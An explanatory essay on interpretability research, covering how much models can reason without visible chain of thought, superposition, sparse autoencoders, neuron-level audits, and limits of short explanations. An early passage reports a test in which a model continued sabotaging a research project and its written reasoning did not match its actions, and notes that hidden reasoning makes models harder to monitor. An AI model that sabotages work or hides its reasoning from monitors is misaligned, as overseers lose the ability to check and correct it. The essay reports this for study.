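These tests all depend on the model writing out some of its reasoning. Researchers measure how much models can do without it using a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing when it has to answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought) describes measuring this on 43 benchmarks.

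*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a time horizon without chain-of-thought of probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra did so well on the existing tasks that researchers need longer ones to measure it properly. Even the low end of the range is long enough for several steps of reasoning that no one could read.

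*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reaches a similar conclusion using questions that require several facts in a row, like finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas but with more steps. Without writing any reasoning, Astra answered many more of them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its author calls the study unsystematic and accepts that Astra may have reached some answers without going through every step.

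Astra's design may be part of the reason. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. Such models pass activity through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so more of the computation can happen between written words. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report when models reason less in visible text, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does report that Astra is harder to monitor.

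Lindsey reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 has moved in the same direction. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on half-finished tasks in which small steps to undermine a research project had already been taken. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that the model continued to undermine the project in 7% of cases. In 65% of those cases, its written reasoning did not match what it did, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same situation, according to monkfrom.earth's *Claude Mythos system card*. The mismatch therefore occurred in fewer than 5 of every 100 runs of an unusual test, and the 65% is not an estimate of how often it occurs in the model's everyday work.

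Written reasoning should remain more informative for long tasks than for short ones. A model that can do perhaps half an hour of human work without notes has to write down intermediate results for a job that would take a person a day, and its later steps then depend on those results. Researchers can check this dependence by changing an intermediate result and seeing whether the final answer changes. If the model doesn't write a step down, they can only test that step by altering the activity inside the network.

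## Whether networks divide into parts that people can understand

Before altering the activity inside a network, a researcher has to decide which part to alter. Gao and colleagues could work with single neurons because they had trained their models to have very few connections. In ordinary networks, most researchers came to think that single neurons were the wrong parts to study, though some of them changed their minds in 2026.

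### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Some neurons are easy to describe, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, also in InceptionV1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so its activity alone reveals very little about what the model is reading.

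The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by having concepts share neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent three concepts. It could use the first neuron for boats, the second for dogs, and both together, at 0.7 each, for teapots. Later layers can recognise a teapot by the combination (0.7, 0.7), but the first neuron on its own responds to both boats and teapots. A photograph of a dog on a boat gives (1, 1), which looks like a very strong teapot signal. If such photographs are rare, the network gains more from representing a third concept than it loses from occasional mistakes. A network with thousands of neurons can use far more combinations that hardly interfere with one another.

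Bricken and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, first tried to train networks without superposition. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time, so the network couldn't spread a concept over several. Neurons could still be polysemantic because of how training scores a language model. For each token, the score, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 1/2 gives about 0.69 and 1/3 gives about 1.10.

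Suppose a text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can give A's token all the probability but must split it among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits the probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated situations.

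### Rewriting the activity as features

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the network as it was and trained a second one, a sparse autoencoder, to untangle it. If x is the list of the neurons' outputs, the autoencoder approximates it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern across the neurons, and b is a fixed starting pattern. Each f is a non-negative number that gives how active the feature is on this input. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training penalises the autoencoder for the difference between the sum and the real activity. It also penalises the total of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero.

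The network with boats, dogs and teapots shows why the second penalty helps. The autoencoder could reproduce the teapot's activity, (0.7, 0.7), using 0.7 of the boat direction plus 0.7 of the dog direction, a total of 1.4, or using the teapot direction alone, a total of about 1. The penalty is lower for the teapot direction, which is the correct answer. But the penalty is also lower for the teapot direction when the photograph shows a dog on a boat, because the total is 1.4 instead of 2 for the boat and dog directions together. The method assumes that few concepts are present at once, and when that assumption fails, it can identify a concept that isn't there.

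Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activity, and examined one set of 4,096 features closely. Many had obvious meanings, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The neurons were much harder to interpret. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which means the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

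Bricken and colleagues didn't claim to know whether the model was composed of these features or the features were just a convenient description. They also looked for a single number to measure how well an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them.

### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

One way to check an autoencoder is to replace a model's activity with the autoencoder's version of it and see how well the model still predicts text. If the features captured everything important, it would predict about as well as before. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) that a replacement at one layer usually makes a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. To study how features in different layers interact, researchers would have to make several replacements at once.

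Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a misleading scale. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss takes more compute later in training. Neel Nanda replied that the point seemed right, but that it is difficult to convert a loss into an amount of compute.

In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published results on a practical task, detecting whether a user's request to a chat model had harmful intent. They wanted the detector to work on jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards), including kinds absent from the training examples. For comparison they used a linear probe. It works like the detector that separated tests from real conversations, except that a program fits its weights to labelled examples.

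The probe classified requests almost perfectly, even unfamiliar kinds. No single autoencoder feature classified even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features did well on those examples and on new requests of the same kinds, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar kinds. The team then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's version of the activity instead of the real activity, and this probe also did worse. The autoencoder had apparently lost information about harmful intent that was present in the model. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

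The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because someone has to know what to look for before labelling the probe's examples. An autoencoder needs no labels and can find something nobody had thought of, and the team did find it useful for noticing faults in datasets. The results also cover only one way of dividing up a network, and another might keep the information that the autoencoder lost.

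*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, proposes dividing a model into basic units that accurately explain its internal activity and keep a clear meaning when the text changes. Neither neurons nor learned features fully meet this standard, but the paper reports units in Gemma and Llama models that do much better.

### The classic examples, read again

If autoencoders lose information, researchers have a reason to look again at the neurons, which lose none. Arora and colleagues reported in January 2026 that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Sparseness had been one of the main reasons to use features, and researchers can get it from neurons without a second network.

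Cammarata went much further in October. He had worked with Chris Olah on the research that made polysemantic neurons famous, and he now argues that they misread their main examples. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of his account, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share. If so, the neuron detects one feature, and it seemed to detect two only because people sorted the photographs by object rather than by shape.

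In another example, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in 2019 in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a group of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This was the only circuit of its kind that they published, and he knows of none from anyone else.

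The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the strongest reason for pessimism, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata trained versions of the network with the same size and training data but with ordinary design improvements that engineers have since adopted, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, the smaller networks should instead have combined more unrelated things in each neuron.

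Cammarata and colleagues made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activity, and the audit treated each sign, or pole, separately. They estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but it used weaker tools on an older model.

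Whether a network divides into understandable parts depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth recursive generalisation and counts the neuron as having one job with offshoots. The neuron's history makes sense of the last response, but a person who knew only that it detected "iy" would fail to predict it. A neuron with an understandable history may therefore still need a longer description than one label.

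The figure also depends on the audit's cutoff for ignoring weak activations. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata considers such cases related, and asks readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide.

*Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's report includes several different objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as hard as they were. Jacob Hilton, who believes that people understand almost nothing about how the best models work, thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) goes further than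 that remark and describes Nanda as disputing the claim. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the argument too far and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Three tests on one model

Potts had a point in October, when the evidence for language models was a preliminary audit. On 10 November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Most of its neurons belong to groups called experts, and a part called the router chooses a few experts for each token.

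They first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. For each token, they set the least active 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that most of the activity in those experts contributes little to an average prediction. But a neuron that is weakly active on one token may be among the most active on the next, so the result doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons could be deleted.

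An average can also hide damage to something rare. If the loss was 2.00 before, it is now about 2.06. That whole rise could come from one token in every hundred, if the model's probability for the correct token in those places fell to about 1/330 of what it was. Nothing suggests that the damage was so concentrated, but we can't rule it out from the average alone. And even if a network depends on only a few neurons at a time, people might not be able to understand any of them.

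To find out whether neurons make sense, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model activate each neuron and which later parts use its output. They grouped similar cases and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. But somebody may still need to know about a mode that contributes little overall. If a neuron in the bank's network mostly detected missed payments and occasionally responded to blank fields, the rare mode would be the reason Marta was denied her loan.

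Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in ordinary English. Another model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage of text. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text.

A judge given a description of a neuron can fairly easily tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text. With the description "Colorado", the judge can tell a passage about Denver from one about tax law, but a vaguer description such as "the American West" might work just as well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Even a judge with a good score can make poor predictions when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that make it fire and 5% of those that don't. The judge will correctly pick out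 95 passages and wrongly pick out 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions will be right.

Tigges and colleagues also ran stricter tests. They removed a neuron, had a model predict its activity token by token from the description, and substituted the predictions for the real values. In the range where neurons are highly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could at best have repaired. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would probably not have worked with vague descriptions. The results come from one model and one choice of texts, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants the methods tested on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

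### What a neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (23 November 2026). Earlier researchers had mostly studied which inputs activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap also studied how the neuron then affects the model's output. Each neuron has one fixed list of numbers. When the neuron is active, it multiplies the list by its activity and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

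In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for questions about the fourth Gospel, which tradition attributes to John. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, though someone comparing only the questions would call it polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

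This makes the neuron much easier to understand as a step in producing the answer, but it helps less with monitoring. A company that wanted an alert whenever its model processed something related to hacking couldn't rely on this neuron, because it would also be active for Bible students. The company would have to look at other neurons to tell the two uses apart.

Facts turned out to be spread over many neurons, as researchers had long suspected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove 15 of the 18 facts they tested, in a model with about 460,000. When they interfered with the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The neurons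 involved in a fact generally represented concepts related to it, so a person could read them one by one and see what each contributed. But deleting a fact may require altering dozens of neurons that also serve other facts.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety. They chose neurons by their descriptions, without labelled examples, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that someone had trained into a model.

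The trained detector tends to beat the readable part here, as it did at DeepMind. This isn't surprising, because a program that can weigh thousands of neurons has more information than one that uses a few. The trained detector is the better choice for a bank that only needs an alarm. The readable part is more useful when nobody has labelled examples of the fault yet, or when somebody needs to know what set off the alarm.

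Even if neurons are readable, superposition may exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to overlap concepts in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlapping everywhere would create too much noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 460,000 neurons all add to a stream only 4,096 numbers wide, so their contributions have to overlap, which makes superposition there plausible. Following a concept from one layer to another requires following it through that stream.

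### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparseness in a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) extended the measurement to 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they looked for the smallest share of neurons they could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than the same 2.9%.

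In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for one token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about 20-fold, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number needed rose sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite.

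A falling share supports Cammarata's claim that large networks don't become more tangled. But a person trying to follow everything that happened on one token has to deal with the number of neurons, and at one minute each, 286,000 neurons would take more than two years of full-time work. An explanation of one behaviour can be far smaller. Gao and colleagues needed only 12 components to explain how a model closes a quotation, though that model was built to be sparse.

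The group also questioned the original figure of 7.8%. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one expert is always on, whichever others the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons too, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. By ranking all the neurons together, the group reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss, so the model is still sparse, but less sparse than the original figure suggested.

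inneratom-ai also checked why neurons in experts look so selective. If a router sends only recipes to one expert, all that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in cooking. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those clusters. Much of the apparent selectivity in these models therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

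This work doesn't test whether 90% of neurons have one main function. The group counted how many neurons a model needs and plans a separate study of what the neurons mean.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation may pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. For example, someone who learns only that two numbers add up to 10 can't identify them, however often they hear the total. Méloux and colleagues argue that the answers to many of the questions researchers ask about networks may not be identifiable either, and that this helps explain why findings in the field vary so much and often fail to generalise.

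The model whose SHAP scores cancelled out, which answers "yes" only when exactly one of its two inputs is on, shows how this can happen. Suppose it has four neurons:

- P outputs 1 when only the first input is on.
- Q outputs 1 when only the second input is on.
- R adds the inputs, so it outputs 0, 1 or 2.
- S outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

The network adds P, Q and R, subtracts twice S, and outputs "yes" if the total is above 0.5. The total is 1 + 1 = 2 with one input on and 2 − 2 = 0 with both on.

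A researcher who switches off neurons R and S will find that P and Q still give every answer correctly, and may report that the network checks whether either input is on alone. Another researcher who switches off P and Q will find that R and S also give every answer correctly, and may report that the network counts the inputs and cancels the count when both are on. The two circuits are equal in size and accuracy, but they use different steps.

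Researchers who settle on R and S can still disagree about what R does. One may think it counts the inputs that are on, and another that it detects whether at least one is on. With P and Q switched off, both accounts predict every "yes" and "no", even when someone copies the value of R or S from one pair of inputs to another. Only the exact size of R's output, which is 2 when both inputs are on, favours the counting account.

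In another 2025 paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues looked for this problem systematically. They trained networks on logical tasks like the one above, keeping them small enough that the researchers could list every possible explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for activity in the network that matched its steps. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

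Researchers could search these networks completely because they were tiny. Nobody can do this for a large model, so the number of rival explanations for its behaviour is unknown. A larger model gives researchers more behaviour to test an explanation against, which should rule out some rivals, but it also has more places where another circuit could fit.

The result is compatible with one true explanation, because a full account of what the four-neuron network computes includes both circuits. Each of the two reports is wrong only if it is presented as the whole mechanism. If P and Q were the whole mechanism, removing them would break the network, but it keeps working. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network, GPT-2 small, when backup heads took over the copying.

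The two readings of R, however, may be descriptions at different levels of precision, with no single correct explanation. "At least one input is on" is true whenever R is above zero, and it leaves out a detail that doesn't affect the answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who mainly want to predict and control a network might accept several explanations, while those who think understanding requires a unique one will need stricter tests.

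The difference matters when a developer repairs a network. Suppose two circuits in the bank's network each treat blank fields like missed payments. The developer finds one, confirms that it can produce Marta's high estimate by itself, and corrects it. The next recent arrival still gets a high estimate because the other circuit still works. The test showed that the first circuit could cause the fault, but the developer also needed to know whether any other circuit could.

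### Readable parts and an understood whole

If every neuron in a large model had one clear job and somebody had written all the jobs down, that would support what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that few of a network's important concepts are beyond human understanding. But having that list still wouldn't amount to understanding the model, just as a beginner who has learned how each chess piece moves won't know why a grandmaster gave up a bishop.

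Networks are hard to understand part by part because the parts interact. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off can form more than a million combinations, and one neuron's effect on the answer can depend on the others. From a list of what each neuron does, researchers can learn that one detects the word "John" and another the word "password", but not what the model will do when someone asks it to crack a password. To predict that, they need to know how the parts combine, a question Cammarata leaves open.

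Cammarata writes that his retrained version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He may be right, but Rozenblit and Keil found that people are poor judges of how well they understand things such as zips and flush toilets. Understanding of the curve circuit in the original network passed a harder test when a researcher built a working replacement by hand. Nobody has done that for a whole network of substantial size. A comparable test for a language model would be to predict its behaviour in an untried situation using only descriptions of its parts.

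AI agents may make the amount of work manageable. Tigges and colleagues already use them to write descriptions, and agents could also trace how thousands of neurons combine. The full account might then be so long that only other programs would read all of it, and people would still depend on a summary.

Many questions can be answered without the whole document. The bank's developer can start from the neurons that respond to a blank credit history and follow their effects forward to the estimate. Readable neurons make that search faster, because the developer can recognise a neuron for missed payments on the way. The developer would then fill in the blank fields on a few hundred files and rerun the network to see whether the repaired network had any other route to the same mistake.

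## What a short explanation leaves out

By rerunning a few hundred files, the developer would probably find a second route to the mistake if the network used it often, but would almost certainly miss it if the network used it for only one applicant in 50,000. Critics who doubt that anyone can summarise a large model rely heavily on rare cases like this.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out in their AI Frontiers essay that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that someone could keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If it captured what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains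 a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a summary keeps the general patterns but loses the exceptions, where the risks often lie. The summary "It brakes for pedestrians" might be true of a driving system almost every time, but omit that the system fails to brake for a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road.

Like Rudin's argument against surrogates, this one applies only to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. The explanation "With her real credit history, Marta's estimate would have been 7%" leaves out nearly everything the network computes, but Marta doesn't need the rest for her appeal.

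Some questions do concern every case. A developer can promise in one sentence that the repaired network never treats blank fields like missed payments, but the grounds for believing the promise may need a longer explanation, because a single exception among all possible applications would make it false. Sharkey and colleagues allow for both kinds of question when they define understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. The compression argument is a strong objection to predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs, but a weak one to many of the practical goals.

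Limiting the promise to realistic inputs doesn't help much. According to a 2022 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, even realistic images vary in a huge number of ways, because any object could enter almost any photograph from any side. Loan applications are simpler, but even if each of the bank's 60 facts could take only two values, there would be more than a quintillion possible applications.

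### How accuracy grows with length

Rate-distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded, describes this trade-off exactly. For any set of data, it gives the length of the shortest description (the "rate") that keeps the error (the "distortion") within a chosen limit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a close analogy with explanations of networks, which also get longer as they get more precise.

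A made-up example shows the usual shape of the curve. Suppose the bank's network has made a million decisions and refused 300,000 people. "Approve everyone" is a very short description of those decisions, but it is wrong 300,000 times. A rule 300 characters long, or 300 bytes, is wrong only 1,000 times. Those 1,000 exceptions follow no pattern anyone can find, so the bank can improve the description only by listing them. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one decision from a million, so each exception takes 20 bits, or 2.5 bytes.

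| Description | Length in bytes | Wrong decisions out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve everyone" | 16 | 300,000 |
| The rule | 300 | 1,000 |
| The rule and half the exceptions | 1,550 | 500 |
| The rule and all the exceptions | 2,800 | 0 |

As the explanation gets longer, the number of errors falls steeply and then levels off. The rule takes 284 extra bytes and removes 299,000 errors, while the list takes another 2,500 bytes and removes the last 1,000. A more efficient code would shorten the list by almost half, but the curve would still level off. Anyone who has room for only a paragraph will therefore give the rule and leave out the list.

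However, the curve depends on how people measure error, and this one counts every wrong decision equally. Suppose ten of the 1,000 exceptions would do someone serious harm. If the bank gave each of those ten as much weight as 1,000 ordinary exceptions, it would list them first, and a 325-byte description would include them all. So a short explanation can keep the cases that matter, but only if someone knows which they are, and with a large model usually nobody does.

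Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a principle from Dmitry Vaintrob's essay *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), that people can interpret a network only at a chosen precision. At low precision, Vaintrob writes, a table of how often short runs of words occur accounts for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model. The table is not an adequate explanation of Llama, because the remaining improvement includes nearly everything that makes the model useful. At very high precision, an explanation would have to cover every accident of training, including single examples that the network had memorised.

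Vaintrob thinks a workable explanation has to leave out such memorised cases. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a passage of obscure fan fiction that fans have copied online a few dozen times. A circuit for recalling it would help the model predict new text, but it hardly belongs in the same category as the model's knowledge of Paris. Vaintrob suggests making the chosen precision explicit by repeating an experiment on weaker versions of the same model, such as copies saved earlier in training, and reporting the loss at which the finding holds.

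An explanation of how a model works in general can sensibly leave out memorised passages. That omission could be disastrous if the explanation is used to guarantee that the model won't reveal a password, since the password may be one of those passages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise expect guarantees about critical systems to need more precise explanations than monitoring or steering does.

### Checking a rule by sampling

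An auditor who receives the 300-byte rule doesn't know that it matches the network on 99.9% of decisions. Suppose she compares the two on 1,000 decisions chosen at random. Each has a 0.999 chance of matching, so the chance that she finds no mismatch is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If she finds none, she can be 95% confident that the rule is wrong on fewer than about 3 decisions in 1,000. She can't conclude that it describes the network perfectly, because it could still be wrong on almost 3,000 of the million decisions.

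The ten harmful cases make up 1 in 100,000 decisions, and her check will miss all ten about 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, she would have to check about 260,000 of the million decisions.

She could do far better if she knew where to look. Suppose all ten harmful cases are among 2,000 recent arrivals. If she uses her 1,000 checks on half of that group, the chance of missing all ten is about (1/2)^10, or roughly 1 in 1,000. An explanation that linked the fault to blank credit histories would have led her to these people, even if it explained very little else about the network. A partial explanation can therefore make a test much more powerful, even though it guarantees nothing by itself.

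### A neuron whose meaning changed with the text

Neither check can show how a network treats kinds of input missing from the records. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly this gap can mislead people trying to label a network's parts. They looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer.

Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, such as the day in 1940 when an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber. In novels, they described people taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but incorrect label.

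Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether they were imagining the patterns. Two people read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern was therefore not evidence that a neuron had a distinct function. Across four collections of sentences, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

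The researchers traced this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activity, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction within one region therefore tend to be close together, and so similar. Some of what the neurons represented did carry over between collections. In novels, 27% of the neuron-word pairs tested showed the word becoming steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction. For 7.4% of pairs, this held in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

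Hendrycks and Hiscott count this case among the field's failures. The fault lies in labelling neurons by their top examples from a single source, and it doesn't contradict the finding by Tigges and colleagues that most neurons have one main function. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" for each of the 768 numbers with which BERT represents a whole sentence, while Tigges and colleagues studied units inside the layers. Still, the advice from Bolukbasi and colleagues to test on several datasets applies to both.

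*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) extends the warning to simplified versions of a network, which can match the original on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. In November 2026 testingthewaters applied a similar argument to Goodfire's results, arguing that the choice of dataset determines how interpretable a model looks. People want to understand models largely because models do unexpected things in new situations, which are a harder test of an explanation than ordinary text. For example, if a neuron has a second function that only jailbreaks trigger, it will seem to have only one function on any dataset without jailbreaks.

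Besides jailbreaks and gibberish, testingthewaters suggests trying glitch tokens, which are strings such as "solidgoldmagikarp" that make some models behave bizarrely. Another suggestion is text that developers emphasised in training, such as a document setting out the model's values. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than someone could from the prompt alone. The post reports no experiments, so it gives Goodfire's team reasons to run more tests but no evidence that their descriptions would fail those tests.

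### A circuit that depended on the letters

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, changed the inputs to test how far their own explanation held. They studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They looked only at how it finds the letter that matches the right answer, not at how it knows the answer. Smaller models find that step hard. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, hardly better than guessing, while the large one scored 68%.

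Lieberum and colleagues picked out 45 of Chinchilla's roughly 5,200 attention heads and blocks of neurons. Transplanting the activity of those 45 from one question to another recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting heads attended to the correct letter and copied it, apparently identifying it by something like "the third item in the list". The researchers could write this account as a few lines of code.

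A complete explanation would work for any list. Replacing line breaks with full stops or semicolons, or deleting the introductory sentence, made no significant difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, a simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Chinchilla itself did badly with the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that trial is a poor test of the explanation.

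The circuit's performance declined with new letters but not with new punctuation, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are only partly right that it declined when the format changed "just slightly". The difference helps show what the explanation leaves out. The heads seem to use both general information about position in a list and something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues expect this specific detail to matter for strange inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, and found it hard to express in code. Their short program captured the general pattern but not the exceptions, much as we would expect from the compression argument.

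*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes assessing models by whether their circuits are stable. A model has a stable circuit if it applies the same reasoning process across versions of a task.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) is about circuits with missing parts. Switching off attention heads one at a time can miss a head that has backups, such as the copying heads in GPT-2 small, but restoring that head in a damaged run repairs the output. When a job needs two heads together, restoring one isn't enough to repair the output, but switching off either one disrupts the job. Researchers must therefore combine the two tests to find all the parts. Lieberum and colleagues relied on restoring activity, and warned that this finds a cross-section of a circuit instead of the whole.

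### The remainder in an attribution graph

The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin also fits in a sentence. It comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how researchers make these graphs and gives figures that show how much the process leaves out.

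Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of features that imitates the model's neurons. A feature can contribute to every layer after the one it reads from. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, this avoids finding the same feature in layer after layer. The imitation is rough. For a small 18-layer model, the best transcoder matched the original model's next token 50% of the time, on a set of prompts that excluded the most predictable tokens. Errors in one layer can also compound in the next.

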